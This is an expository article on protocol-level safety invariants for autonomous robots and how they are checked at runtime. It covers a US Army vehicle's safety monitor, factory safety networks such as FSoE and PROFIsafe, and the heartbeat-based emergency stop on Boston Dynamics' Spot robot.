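# Protocol-level safety invariants for autonomous robots: what they can guarantee and how they are checked at runtime

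## What a safety invariant is, and what it means to put one in a protocol

A safety invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment a robot operates, whatever commands a program sends it. For example, the robot must not move after an emergency stop until a person clears the stop, and it must never exceed the speed limit its operator has set. Engineers can leave such conditions to each program that drives the robot, or they can write them into the robot's protocol, which is the agreed set of messages and message-handling rules that the robot, its parts and its operators use to communicate. A condition in the protocol binds every program that commands the robot, including programs written later.

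Checking a few stated conditions while the robot runs is much easier than verifying the whole program that drives it, because nobody has to understand that program in full. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, starts from the problem that exhaustive verification does not scale to systems of realistic size and does not work for a machine-learned component whose behaviour nobody can determine at design time.

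### A monitor on an Army vehicle

In 2010 the US Army was testing the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, a six-wheeled robotic vehicle that weighed 9.6 tons and could exceed 50 miles an hour, according to Osborn and Kerbrat (2010), in *Army testing rugged, autonomous robot vehicle*. A year earlier Wagner, Koopman and colleagues (2009), in *Building Safer UGVs with Run-time Safety Invariants*, had described a component meant to let people work near it (a UGV is an unmanned ground vehicle). They called it the Safety Monitor, and its job was to stop the vehicle if any one of four things happened:

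1. The operator commanded an emergency stop. The operator's interface sent the command in data packets with an error-detection code, and the monitor read those packets.
2. The operator's interface went silent. Each valid packet served as a heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is alive and connected.
3. The vehicle controller, the software that issued driving commands, went silent. The monitor listened in on those commands and treated each valid one as a heartbeat.
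4. The vehicle exceeded its speed limit. The operator's packets carried the setting of a speed-limit switch, and the controllers of the wheel motors reported wheel speeds, which the monitor averaged and compared with the limit.

The list is short because the designers described symptoms rather than causes. They began with a tree of possible faults, several of which led to speeding. The controller might misread the message that set the speed limit, fail to store the limit, or fail to apply it to outgoing commands, or the wheel controllers might malfunction on their own. A list with a separate check for each fault would be long and probably incomplete. All of these faults result in a measured speed above the limit, so a single comparison catches them, along with any causes of speeding that the designers hadn't thought of.

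The monitor stopped the vehicle by pulling low one input to a circuit, which applied the mechanical brakes whenever any input to that circuit went low. The vehicle then stayed stopped until all the conditions held again and the operator issued a reset. If the monitor failed a self-check, it halted, and an independent hardware watchdog triggered the stop. A watchdog is a timer that triggers the safe state if an expected message does not arrive in time.

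The vehicle has all the parts that later systems share. A runtime monitor observes a running system and checks whether a stated property still holds. Enforcement means acting on the monitor's result, either by blocking, replacing or cancelling a command or by moving the robot to its safe state. The safe state is the condition a robot enters when an invariant fails or can no longer be checked, usually a standstill. In *RV-ECU*, Daian, Manja and colleagues (2016) built the same parts into cars, with a unit that checks and enforces safety rules on the vehicle's message bus.

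Wagner and colleagues then found a weakness in their own scheme. The speed readings came from a vendor's motor controllers, which they could not inspect, and a firmware change or a failed sensor might produce false readings. They added magnetic sensors in the wheel hubs, wired directly to the monitor and with largely separate power supplies, and a fifth condition that stops the vehicle if the two speed measurements disagree. Unlike the first four conditions, which concern the vehicle and the people commanding it, the fifth concerns the evidence the monitor relies on. Without it, the fourth condition would have been only as reliable as the vendor's firmware.

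The remaining program was simple. It ran a single loop that read the inputs, evaluated a handful of true-or-false conditions, updated its state, set the brake output and reported its status. According to Wagner and colleagues, testing and verification typically take 80% of a project's resources, which was a major reason to confine the safety-critical part to a small program. The monitor was also completely independent of the vehicle's other systems, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs*, so engineers could test it separately from the driving software.

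### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists divide the requirements on a running system into safety properties, which rule out something bad, and liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P reaches a step after which no continuation can bring it back into P. In symbols, for every run σ not in P there is a number i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any continuation β, where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. P is a liveness property if any finite sequence of states can be continued into a run in P. The paper also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

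"The robot never touches a person" is a safety property. "The robot delivers the parcel" is a liveness property, since a robot that has wandered for an hour may still deliver it. The newsletter Computer Things observes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A robot that nobody ever switches on therefore satisfies them all, but it never delivers a parcel.

The technical meaning of "safety" differs slightly from the everyday one. One of the Army designers' goals was that the vehicle could be stopped on command. If that means "it stops eventually", it is a liveness property, which is of little use to somebody standing in front of the vehicle. Adding a deadline, such as "it stops within three seconds", makes it a safety property, because it definitely fails if the vehicle is still moving when the deadline passes.

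In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which properties a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program step by step and halt it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor sees only the run in progress, so the rule must be one that each run passes or fails on its own. The monitor can't see future steps, and the program might end at any moment, so it must reject a run that is in breach now, even if a later step would have fixed the breach. It must also do so after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these requirements is a safety property, so the monitor can stop a robot from doing harm but can't enforce other kinds of properties, such as a requirement that the robot finish a job.

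Schneider models the monitor as a small state machine. One example forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. The machine allows any action until the program reads a file, then moves to a state with no transition for sending, so an attempt to send ends the program. In the emergency-stop rule, a stop command likewise moves the machine to a state with no transition for motion, where it stays until the operator resets it. Researchers later proved that monitors able to insert and suppress actions can enforce some properties beyond safety. A robot's monitor is often of this kind, since it may replace a bad command with a braking command.

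The converse is false, however. Some safety properties cannot be enforced by any such monitor, and for robots this matters more than the original result. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The breach happens at a definite moment, but to prevent it the monitor would have to stop time.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as clock ticks and failures. A monitor can enforce a rule only if it never has to prevent an action that it can only observe. For example, it can enforce "No login for three time units after a failure" by refusing the login. It can't enforce "Every request gets an answer within three time units", because the event that breaks this rule is a clock tick, which the monitor can't prevent.

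For a robot, many of the events that lead to harm are ones a monitor can observe but not prevent. A monitor can block a command to accelerate, but it can't stop a pedestrian from stepping off the kerb or undo the momentum of a nine-ton vehicle already in motion. Strictly speaking, the Army vehicle's speed limit was not enforceable as stated, because a vehicle rolling downhill can exceed the limit without any command for a monitor to block. The monitor could instead guarantee that the brakes would go on soon after the measured speed passed the limit. Similarly, for the heartbeat conditions, no monitor can keep a radio link from failing, but it can keep the vehicle from driving for long without one.

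De Niza and colleagues account for momentum by shrinking the region in which the robot may operate. Their example is a drone that must stay inside a virtual fence. Every position inside the fence is safe, but if the drone is a metre from the edge and flying outward, no command can stop it from leaving. They therefore define a smaller set of "enforceable" states, from each of which some available command keeps the drone within that set until the next check. Their monitor passes any command that does this and replaces any other, for instance with an order to hover. The margin at the fence has to cover the distance the drone can fly between checks plus the distance it drifts before the correction takes effect. If the main software misses its deadline for producing a command, a separate piece of verified code issues a safe default. Runtime assurance is the general term for this arrangement, in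 which a trusted monitor can take over from an untrusted controller.

### One rule in the protocol, or one in each program

Suppose six programs can command a robot, among them a navigation package, a remote-control screen and a routine that drives it to its charger. If each program enforces the speed limit itself, six teams have to implement it, and the robot's safety depends on the most careless team. Wika and Knight's *A Safety Kernel Architecture* proposed a small kernel that enforces safety policies independently of the application programs, so that engineers can verify the kernel instead of a mass of application software. Rushby's earlier *Kernels for Safety?* (1989) argued that a kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur. A robot that fails to sound its horn commits a fault of omission, which the application must still prevent. RCAN, a protocol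 for AI-driven robots, is a recent use of the same idea.

All of this depends on complete mediation, which means that every command able to move the robot has to pass through the check. The term comes from computer security, and Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to stored data in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wanted the check to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and those are good places to look for gaps on a robot too. An arm may move to its home position at power-up before the monitor is running, or a technician may plug a laptop straight into the motor controller. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and they distrusted systems that reuse an old permission instead of checking again. Schneider similarly warns that a rule against sending messages works only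 if its author has found every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

The Army's designers avoided much of this trouble. Their monitor read driving commands without filtering them, and it applied brakes that no other component could override. It worked the same way regardless of which program had sent the command or what route the command took.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a mechanism shared by all users has to satisfy all of them, and that a mistake in it can harm them all. Where there is a choice, they prefer to give each user a library routine that the user can replace. That advice doesn't suit a safety invariant, which has to apply to every program and so can't be replaceable by any of them. Their warning is still a good reason to keep the shared part small. So is their observation that errors in a protection mechanism don't show up in normal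 use, since a broken speed check goes unnoticed until a program tries to exceed the limit.

A deeper objection comes from network design. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that a communication system cannot provide some functions completely and correctly without help from the applications at its endpoints. Its main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can verify every packet, but the file can still be corrupted on a disk, in memory or by the copying software. A careful program therefore has to read back the finished copy and compare it with the original, and once it does that, the network's checks only save time.

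Programmers at MIT skipped this last step because their network verified data on each hop between gateways, and they assumed that made it reliable. But no checksum covered the data while it was inside a gateway, and one gateway developed a fault there that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time, the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printed listings.

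The Army vehicle had the same weakness before it got its hub sensors. Its internal bus could deliver a speed reading without error, but the reading could still be false if the device that produced it was faulty. Similarly, an acknowledgement can confirm that a stop message reached the robot, but the operator wants to know whether the wheels have stopped turning, which requires measuring them.

This restricts protocol-level rules without ruling them out. The end-to-end argument is about services that an application wants and could perform for itself, whereas a safety invariant has to hold even when the application is wrong. Saltzer and colleagues allow for that case, accepting that a network might encrypt all its traffic as an extra safeguard against a program that would otherwise leak data, even though careful programs do their own encryption. They also call their argument a guideline and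 tell designers to identify the ends carefully. On a robot, the end that matters is at the motors and brakes, where commands turn into motion. A check there can apply the protocol's rules to every program and still measure what the robot actually does.

The argument does exclude rules about things that never appear in the messages or the measurements. A protocol can carry the time since the last heartbeat, the sender of a command, a speed and a position. It usually carries no information about whether the cup in the gripper is full of boiling water, and then only the application might have what it needs to check this.

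### Why a rule about distance is a rule about time and brakes

Perhaps the most natural safety rule for a moving robot is that it must always stop before it reaches a person. Whether it can depends on the response time t, the delay between a hazard arising and the robot starting to brake. At speed v the robot covers a distance v·t in that time. If it then slows at a constant rate b, it needs a further v²/(2b) to come to rest, so the total stopping distance is

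d = v·t + v²/(2b)

The Army vehicle had a target speed of 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second. If we assume, for illustration, a response time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 11 metres before braking starts and 49 metres while braking, 60 in all. If a person appears 50 metres ahead, the vehicle will hit them even if every message arrives and the monitor works perfectly. At 40 km/h the same vehicle stops in 18 metres. That is why Wagner and colleagues expected an enforced speed limit, along with reliable stopping, to reduce the distance that people have to keep from the vehicle.

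The protocol's timing directly affects t. If the operator's radio fails at the moment of danger, the vehicle keeps driving until the watchdog times out, and at 80 km/h each second of that wait adds 22 metres to the stopping distance. The assumed value of b, and therefore the figure of 60 metres, is for level ground. Osborn and Kerbrat report that the vehicle could handle a 60-percent slope, where gravity would pull it downhill at about 5 metres per second squared and cancel the assumed braking entirely.

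Anyone assessing a safety invariant needs to ask four questions. What exactly does it guarantee, in quantities a machine can measure? What assumptions about brakes, clocks, sensors and nearby people does that guarantee depend on? Who or what checks it, and can a command bypass the check? If the invariant is violated, does the robot refuse the command, slow down or stop, and who may let it move again?

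## Factory safety networks: stopping a machine over an untrusted cable

An emergency-stop button in a factory used to need its own wires. Standards and regulations kept software and data networks out of safety work, so buttons and door switches acted on the motors through relays, according to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016). That organisation, an association of equipment makers and users, published the first PROFIsafe specification in 1999. PROFIsafe, which now runs on a factory humanoid too, sends stop signals over the same cable as ordinary control data. Safety over EtherCAT (FSoE) does the same on EtherCAT, a network for machines and robots.

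Both protocols treat the network as a black channel. *Industrial communication networks* (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2010) defines this as a channel "without available evidence of design or validation according to IEC 61508", the basic standard for safety-related electronics. The cables, switches and network chips don't have to be proven fit for safety work, because the devices at the two ends do all the checking, as the end-to-end argument recommends.

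An FSoE message travels inside an ordinary EtherCAT message as a block of data that the network carries without interpreting. According to the EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT* (2019), a standard machine controller with no safety certificate may forward the message, and it can cross uncertified gateways or a radio link. The sending and receiving devices typically each have two processors that both run the safety protocol.

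### A machine that runs only while messages keep arriving

FSoE calls the two ends of a connection the master and the slave. The master is usually a safety controller, and the slave might be a motor drive or a door switch. They exchange messages, or frames, in a fixed cycle:

1. The master sends a frame with the values for the slave's outputs, such as permission for a motor to turn. As it sends the frame, it starts a watchdog timer.
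2. The slave checks the frame. If the frame is valid, the slave replies with a frame of its own, which carries its inputs, such as whether a door is closed.
3. The master checks the reply. Only after a valid reply does it build the next frame and start a new cycle.

The slave runs a watchdog too. If either side waits too long for a valid frame, it drops the connection and the outputs go to their safe state.

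Permission to run has to arrive again in every cycle, so a stop doesn't depend on a special message getting through. A severed cable stops the motor as a pressed button does, but later, when the watchdog timer runs out.

Before a motor can turn at all, the connection has to pass through five states in order. CODESYS's *FSOESTATE (ENUM)*, part of the documentation for a widely used controller programming system, and Beckhoff's *EL6900-FB User Manual* describe what happens in each:

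- **Reset.** The connection starts here after power-up and returns here after any communication error.
- **Session.** The two ends exchange session numbers.
- **Connection.** The master sends a connection ID, which must be unique in the whole system, and the address of the slave it means to reach.
- **Parameter.** The master sends the watchdog time and the slave's own safety settings.
- **Data.** The cycles now carry real inputs and outputs.

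The safety invariant is that outputs may leave the safe state only when the connection is in the Data state. A frame in that state carries one of two commands, which TechOverflow's *FSoE* (2026) lists as ProcessData and FailSafeData, and the outputs become active only on ProcessData. The master can therefore hold a machine still by sending FailSafeData, without breaking the connection. An expired watchdog, a failed checksum or a reset frame sends the connection back to Reset, and it has to go through all the states again before returning to Data.

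According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, a safety function usually may not return to normal operation without human intervention, even after the connection is restored. PROFIsafe therefore has one signal that requests an operator's acknowledgement and another that passes it on. After an error, PROFIsafe replaces the real values with zeros, which normally cut the power. Some devices, such as a burner's ventilator, may be safer running, so the protocol also has a separate flag that triggers a device's own safe state.

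### Eight ways to lose a message

IEC 61784-3, the standard behind both protocols, lists eight kinds of communication error. FSoE counters them with a sequence number, a watchdog, a connection ID and a checksum. OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures* matches errors to measures for OPC UA Safety, another protocol that follows the standard. In the terms used for FSoE, the match looks like this:

| Error | What happens | What catches it |
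|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Some bits change on the way | Checksum |
| Unintended repetition | An old message arrives again | Sequence number, watchdog |
| Incorrect sequence | Messages arrive in the wrong order | Sequence number |
| Loss | A message never arrives | Sequence number, watchdog |
| Unacceptable delay | A message arrives too late | Watchdog |
| Insertion | An extra message arrives from elsewhere | Sequence number |
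| Masquerade | A message from another source passes for a valid safety message | Sequence number, connection ID, checksum |
| Addressing | A message reaches the wrong device | Connection ID |

A checksum alone can't detect a repeated message. Suppose a network switch stores a frame reporting that a door is closed, then delivers it again after someone has opened the door. The repeated frame is uncorrupted and comes from the genuine sender, but it is out of date.

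PROFIsafe detects stale messages using a number that is never sent over the cable. Both ends generate the same pseudorandom series of 32-bit numbers, and each includes the current number when it computes the checksum. The sender of the stale door message used an earlier number, so the checksums don't match and the receiver rejects the message. Each connection starts its series from a different value, derived from its address, so the comparison also helps detect a message from the wrong connection. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, a single alternating bit would have been enough if switches didn't store messages.

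### One failure in a billion hours

No checksum catches every error, because a damaged message can by chance still match its checksum. The designers therefore have to show that this happens rarely enough. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and at SIL 3 a complete function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 10⁷ hours. "Complete" includes everything from the sensor to the brake. With PFH standing for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, the contributions add up:

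PFH(function) = PFH(sensor) + PFH(logic) + PFH(actuator) + PFH(connection)

IEC 61784-3 strongly recommends that communication account for at most 1% of the dangerous failure rate allowed for a safety function. At SIL 3, this limits the connection to less than one dangerous failure per 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. The other 99% is left for the sensors, logic and actuators, so an engineer can choose those parts almost as if the network were perfect.

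The EtherCAT Technology Group bases this figure for FSoE on a bit error probability of 10⁻², or one wrong bit in a hundred. The shortest FSoE frame has 48 bits, so if errors strike each bit independently, about 38% of these frames would arrive damaged. A machine on such a cable would hardly ever get out of Reset. Any network that can keep a machine running is therefore far better than the calculation assumes, which is why FSoE puts no restrictions on the cable.

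The OPC Foundation calculates the figure for OPC UA Safety differently, multiplying the rate of corrupted messages by the chance that a corrupted message passes the check. For its 32-bit checksum, that chance is at most 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, slightly worse than the one in 2³² (2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰) expected if messages passed at random. To cap the rate, the receiver at SIL 3 allows no more than one detected error an hour. A second error within the hour switches it to fail-safe values until an operator acknowledges the fault. One error per hour times 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, which is within the limit. The receiver therefore checks the assumed error rate while the machine runs and stops the machine if errors exceed it.

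These calculations depend on how errors occur. In the standard's basic model, each bit flips independently, but a burst of interference can damage several neighbouring bits at once. An amendment in IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024) adds a model for such bursts. The OPC Foundation show that some message lengths also raise the chance of an undetected error by several orders of magnitude, and their protocol doesn't support those lengths.

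### Who checks the devices

A failure rate computed for the protocol does not cover programming errors in its implementation. An FSoE device therefore has to pass a conformance test with approved test cases, run by the inspection company TÜV Süd. Its maker also has it tested for resistance to electromagnetic interference, at higher levels than for ordinary equipment. Finally, a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products, examines the device and how its maker developed it.

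The PROFIsafe protocol is a finite state machine, so its developers were able to systematically generate every possible case, including ones the protocol should reject. They report a mathematical proof that it works correctly even with more than two independent errors. An automated tester now runs the same cases against each new device. This is strong evidence about the message handling, but it doesn't cover the rest of the device. The IEC warns that adding a safety protocol to a standard device doesn't make it a safety device.

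### Perfect messages about an empty room

These measures guarantee that a stop request arrives in time or that the receiver detects its absence and stops the machine anyway. They don't guarantee that the sensor detected the person. A laser scanner aimed at the wrong patch of floor will report that the area is clear, and its report will pass every check in the table. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, PROFIsafe protects against transmission errors but not against errors inside the devices.

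Some of the remaining assumptions are easy to overlook. FSoE assumes that connection IDs are unique, which a configuration tool has to check before the machine runs. A stop request must also last long enough for the protocol to carry it. In PROFIsafe, it must last for at least two successive message numbers, so a sensor that detects a hand only for an instant has to hold the signal for that long.

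People can also defeat the protocol. A noisy cable makes the machine stop, which is safe in itself, but PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that frequent needless stops may tempt production staff to tamper with the safety functions or remove them.

### Forged messages and the cost of preventing them

Checksums catch accidental errors but not deliberate forgery, because anyone who knows the published formula can compute a correct checksum for a false message. IEC 61784-3 sets no security requirements. PROFIsafe relies on keeping the safety network in a closed zone behind firewalls and encrypted gateways, which protects against outsiders but does little once an attacker is inside.

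Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, connecting a machine placed on the market from 20 January 2027 to another device or to the internet must not create a hazard. The draft standard prEN 50742 sets out how manufacturers can comply, and its final version was in a formal vote in October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. The draft assigns each safety function a level according to the threat, from SRSL 0 for isolated machines, which need no particular security measures, to SRSL 3 for machines exposed to capable attackers.

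The usual defence against forgery is a message authentication code, which works like a checksum but depends on a secret key. To measure how this affects timing, Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, connected a wireless sensor to a controller through a gateway and timed 10,000 cycles in each configuration. They ran the tests in an ordinary office with other Wi-Fi networks running.

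Computing the codes took almost no time, raising the average delay on the radio link from the sensor from 1.50 to 1.86 milliseconds. The problem was the extra bytes, which reduced the number of devices the link could serve on each track (one of a base station's radio channels). Each track could serve eight devices without any safety layer, four with the safety header and checksum, and two once the four-byte authentication code was added. A factory that wanted the same number of sensors as without a safety layer would therefore need four times as many tracks.

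Between the gateway and the controller, the team compared three kinds of network. The delays are in milliseconds:

| Network | Average, no safety layer | Average, safety layer | Average, safety layer and encryption | Longest, safety layer and encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cable | 1.8 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 76.8 |
| Private 5G | 15.4 | 27.0 | 30.9 | 59.4 |

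The safety layer adds far more delay than the encryption, because it needs a request and a reply while a plain message needs only one trip. Beuster and colleagues conclude that private 5G might suit safety functions better than Wi-Fi 6 because its delays stay within a predictable range, so engineers can set a shorter watchdog timeout without causing needless stops.

Their figures support this only weakly. The longest delays on the two networks differ by 17 milliseconds, and both exceed 50 milliseconds. If each cycle lasted 50 milliseconds, the interval between sensor readings, the 10,000 cycles took just over eight minutes. The longest delay on either network would probably be greater over a full shift, and a watchdog that trips once in 10,000 cycles would stop the machine several times an hour.

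### How close a person may stand

A machine's designer has to turn such delays into a distance. PROFIsafe's method adds up the worst-case delays of the sensor, the controller, the output device and the two network trips between them. It then assumes that one of these parts fails at the worst moment, and adds the extra time before that part's watchdog reacts. The total is the response time. By convention a hand moves at no more than 2 metres per second, so a light curtain that can detect a single finger has to be at least

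s = 2 m/s × response time

from the dangerous part.

*Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time on a Private 5G* (Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues, 2024) reports the response time of a wireless emergency stop. In the test cell, robots moved goods between two conveyor belts, and a stop button and a light barrier were connected to the controller by radio and private 5G. The researchers made the button's signal switch every 200 milliseconds and recorded 14,580 responses. The average response took 66.8 milliseconds, more than 99% took less than 99 milliseconds, and the slowest took 113.5 milliseconds. Adding up the longest delay in each part of the chain gave a worst case of 149.6 milliseconds, which corresponds to a distance of 0.3 metres.

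That distance is short for a stop signal that crosses a mobile phone network twice, but it's too short to use as a safety distance. The calculation leaves out the robot's braking time. If an arm took another 300 milliseconds to stop, the distance would be 0.9 metres. The test also ran without a safety protocol on the 5G link, which the team left for future work, and the 2026 measurements suggest that one would add more than ten milliseconds to the trip. The worst case is built only from measured delays, so it doesn't allow for a part failing and leaving the machine to wait for a watchdog.

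In *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024) tested a portable stop button that switches base stations as its owner walks between production cells. The button has no working connection during this handover. With a weak but usable signal, 99% of handovers took less than 0.95 seconds, though some took up to about 2.6. If the watchdog timeout is shorter than the handover, the machine stops whenever somebody carries the button into the next cell, but if it is longer, a press may have no effect for a second or more, in which time a hand can move two metres. The team suggest triggering the handover at a safe moment or in a safe area, or giving the button two radios so that it can connect to the new base station before leaving the old one.

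## Spot: a walking robot that must keep hearing from its operator

Spot is a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. It weighs about 32 kilograms, climbs stairs and inspects places such as factories and disaster sites. It usually has no cable to its operator. A person steers it from a tablet, or a program steers it over Wi-Fi or another radio link. Boston Dynamics calls any such program, including the one on the tablet, a client.

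Up to version 3.2 of the robot's software, Spot's motors would not switch on unless at least one client kept confirming that it could reach the robot. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes how a client obtains this permission to move:

1. **Configuration.** A client sends the robot a list of the endpoints it should expect to hear from. An endpoint is a program that can stop the robot, and each has a role and a timeout. One of them must have the role "PDB_rooted", which means that the robot's firmware verifies its messages.
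2. **Registration.** Each program on the list registers with the robot.
3. **Check-in.** Each endpoint then keeps sending check-ins, which are its heartbeat. Every check-in carries a stop level, and the level NONE means that the endpoint has no objection to the motors running.

The motors may have power only while four conditions hold:

- The robot has a valid configuration.
- Every endpoint in the configuration has registered.
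- Every endpoint has checked in with the level NONE.
- For every endpoint, the time since its last check-in is shorter than its timeout.

Any one endpoint can stop Spot, so adding a second can only make it stop more readily. The check acts on motor power rather than on individual commands, so no program can bypass it by sending a walking command.

Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes a separate permission, called a lease, that a client needs to drive the robot. Only one client at a time can hold the lease on Spot's body, and the robot rejects commands from any other. If the holder goes too long without communicating with the robot, the lease becomes "stale" and another client may take it. An E-Stop check-in doesn't need a lease, so a colleague with a laptop can stop a robot that somebody else is driving.

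### Permission that expires

Without a heartbeat, Spot would walk until it received a stop message. If the radio dropped that message, the robot would keep walking. An acknowledgement would help only if it arrived. Otherwise, the operator couldn't tell whether the stop message or only the reply had been lost.

Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two armies can win only if they attack together, and their generals can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. No exchange of messages, however long, can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan could, and take the one with the fewest messages. The enemy may capture the last messenger, and the general who sent him would never know, so that general must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the messenger never arrives. The generals can therefore leave out the last message, which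 contradicts the assumption that no plan uses fewer.

A heartbeat makes it unnecessary to solve this problem, because the robot and the operator no longer have to agree on anything. Each check-in lets Spot move until a timeout expires, which the robot measures on its own clock. An operator who gets no reply can stop checking in and wait. Once the timeout has passed, Spot must be stopping, even though no message has confirmed it. As with the factory watchdogs, a failed link is enough to stop the robot.

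The guarantee runs from when a check-in arrives, so stale messages are a danger here too. If the tablet broke while the network still held a hundred of its check-ins, and the robot accepted them as they gradually arrived, the robot could keep walking for a long time with nobody in control.

Spot's protocol prevents this with a challenge. The robot's answer to each check-in contains a new 64-bit number, and the next check-in must return that number's bitwise complement, meaning the number with every bit flipped. If the number ends in 10110010, the reply must end in 01001101. A check-in with a wrong reply doesn't reset the timer. An endpoint can't prepare the next reply before it has seen the next challenge, so at most one valid check-in can be on its way when the endpoint fails. If it arrives just before the timeout T runs out, the robot can keep operating for another T seconds. Spot therefore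 begins to stop within T of the last valid check-in's arrival, and within 2T of the endpoint's failure.

Like a factory network's checksum, the check-in reply doesn't protect against an attacker. It shows only that a working program received a recent message, not that a person is watching. In the client library published by Boston Dynamics (2023), a background thread sends the check-ins, by default every third of the timeout, so the link can lose one without stopping the robot. The thread keeps running if the operator leaves, and it may keep running even if the rest of the program has frozen. Developers can supply a function that the thread calls before each check-in, and the check-ins end if the function returns false. This function could, for example, require somebody to keep a button pressed.

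Movement commands can also expire. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* advises developers to send short-lived commands repeatedly, so that the robot runs out of commands to follow if the client crashes.

### Sitting down before the power goes off

An endpoint can stop Spot using one of two stop levels. CUT removes motor power immediately, while SETTLE_THEN_CUT has the robot try to stop and sit down first.

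Spot needs motor power to stay standing, unlike a wheeled vehicle on level ground. If its motors lose power, the 32-kilogram robot drops to the floor, and on a staircase it may tumble onto anyone below. According to Boston Dynamics, a missed check-in cut the power immediately in version 1.0, so any lapse in the radio link could make the robot fall. Version 1.1 added the option of sitting before the power cut. Boston Dynamics announced that version 2.0 made the drop after a power cut more controlled.

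Spot now responds to a missed check-in in two stages, which Boston Dynamics (2022) defined in the file that specifies the service's messages. The robot tries to sit when the first timeout expires, and the power goes off when the second expires, whatever position the robot is in. If the client doesn't set the second timeout, it typically follows the first by three or four seconds, about the time Spot needs to sit down. The second timeout matters if the robot can't sit, for instance because a leg is stuck.

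Sitting isn't safe everywhere. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* for version 2.0 warns that a robot that loses its signal on stairs or a slope may slide or fall as it tries to sit. It also tells operators not to use the emergency stop on stairs if a collapsing robot would do more harm than one that keeps going. The watchdog can't make that exception because the four conditions don't include the robot's location.

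### Eighteen hours without contact

With the tablet described in the user guide, Spot sat down after 3 seconds without contact and switched off its motors after 8. Other clients can choose their own timeouts. The "PDB_rooted" endpoint's timeout can be up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. This limit is just below 2¹⁶ (65,536), so it probably reflects the size of a firmware counter rather than a judgement about safety.

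Boston Dynamics (2024) gives Spot's top speed as 1.6 metres per second. If the robot walks in a straight line at that speed, it covers the following distances between the last check-in and the moment it begins to stop:

| Timeout | Distance |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.8 metres |
| 30 seconds | 48 metres |
| 5 minutes | 480 metres |
| 65,530 seconds | 105 kilometres |

The last figure is only theoretical, because the battery lasts about 90 minutes in normal operation, enough for 8.6 kilometres at most. A client that sets the longest timeout still satisfies the protocol, since the endpoint has registered and checked in and its timer is running. But the battery will be flat long before the timer runs out, so the guarantee has no practical effect.

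Even the shortest timeout in the table doesn't protect a person nearby. Boston Dynamics tells people to stay at least 2 metres from a working Spot, but the robot can cover that distance in 1.25 seconds. A 3-second timeout limits how far the robot can travel with nobody in control. In the meantime, Spot depends on its cameras to avoid collisions, and the user guide warns that it can't predict the paths of moving objects and may walk into glass doors.

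The length of the timeout matters more because clients can set it, not only a site's safety officer. The library call `force_simple_setup` replaces the robot's entire configuration with a single endpoint, so if a colleague's laptop was the second endpoint, it is removed. Spot can't keep walking through such a change, but the sources differ on how the protocol prevents it. According to the 2022 message file, the robot refuses a new configuration while its motors are on, whereas *Robot Services* says the change cuts the power abruptly.

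### Out of radio range

The E-Stop service suits a robot with an operator nearby, and at first Spot always had one. When the tablet connected directly to the robot's Wi-Fi, the range was typically no more than 50 metres, and walls shortened it. Spot could already repeat a recorded route by itself, but the user guide for version 2.0 required the controller to stay connected throughout.

Customers wanted inspections without an operator. Engadget's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot has learned to replan its routes* reports that version 3.0 of Spot's software let the robot carry out scheduled missions with no people involved. Oitzman (2021) covered the release that September in *Boston Dynamics Spot learns new skills with 3.0 release*. Missions run on the robot's own computer. Boston Dynamics' *Autowalk Service* lists resilience to lost communication as a reason to use them, because a client sends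 one request to start the mission and never has to contact the robot again.

That conflicts with a rule that the robot may move only while it keeps hearing from a client. A short timeout would end the mission the first time a concrete wall blocked the signal, and a timeout long enough for the whole mission would make the rule pointless. A client could also run on a computer mounted on Spot's back, where it would never lose contact. Boston Dynamics intended endpoints to run off the robot, but a check-in doesn't show where its sender is.

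Sitting down is also a problem if nobody can reach the robot to fetch it. For such places, Boston Dynamics offers AutoReturn, which walks Spot back along its recent path to try to regain the signal. The company warns in *AutoReturn Service* that the robot then walks unsupervised, may end up in a worse position, and can endanger people nearby. An E-Stop timeout overrides the return and makes Spot sit down partway. The company advises users to keep that timeout as short as possible, but acknowledges that AutoReturn may not work well with a short one.

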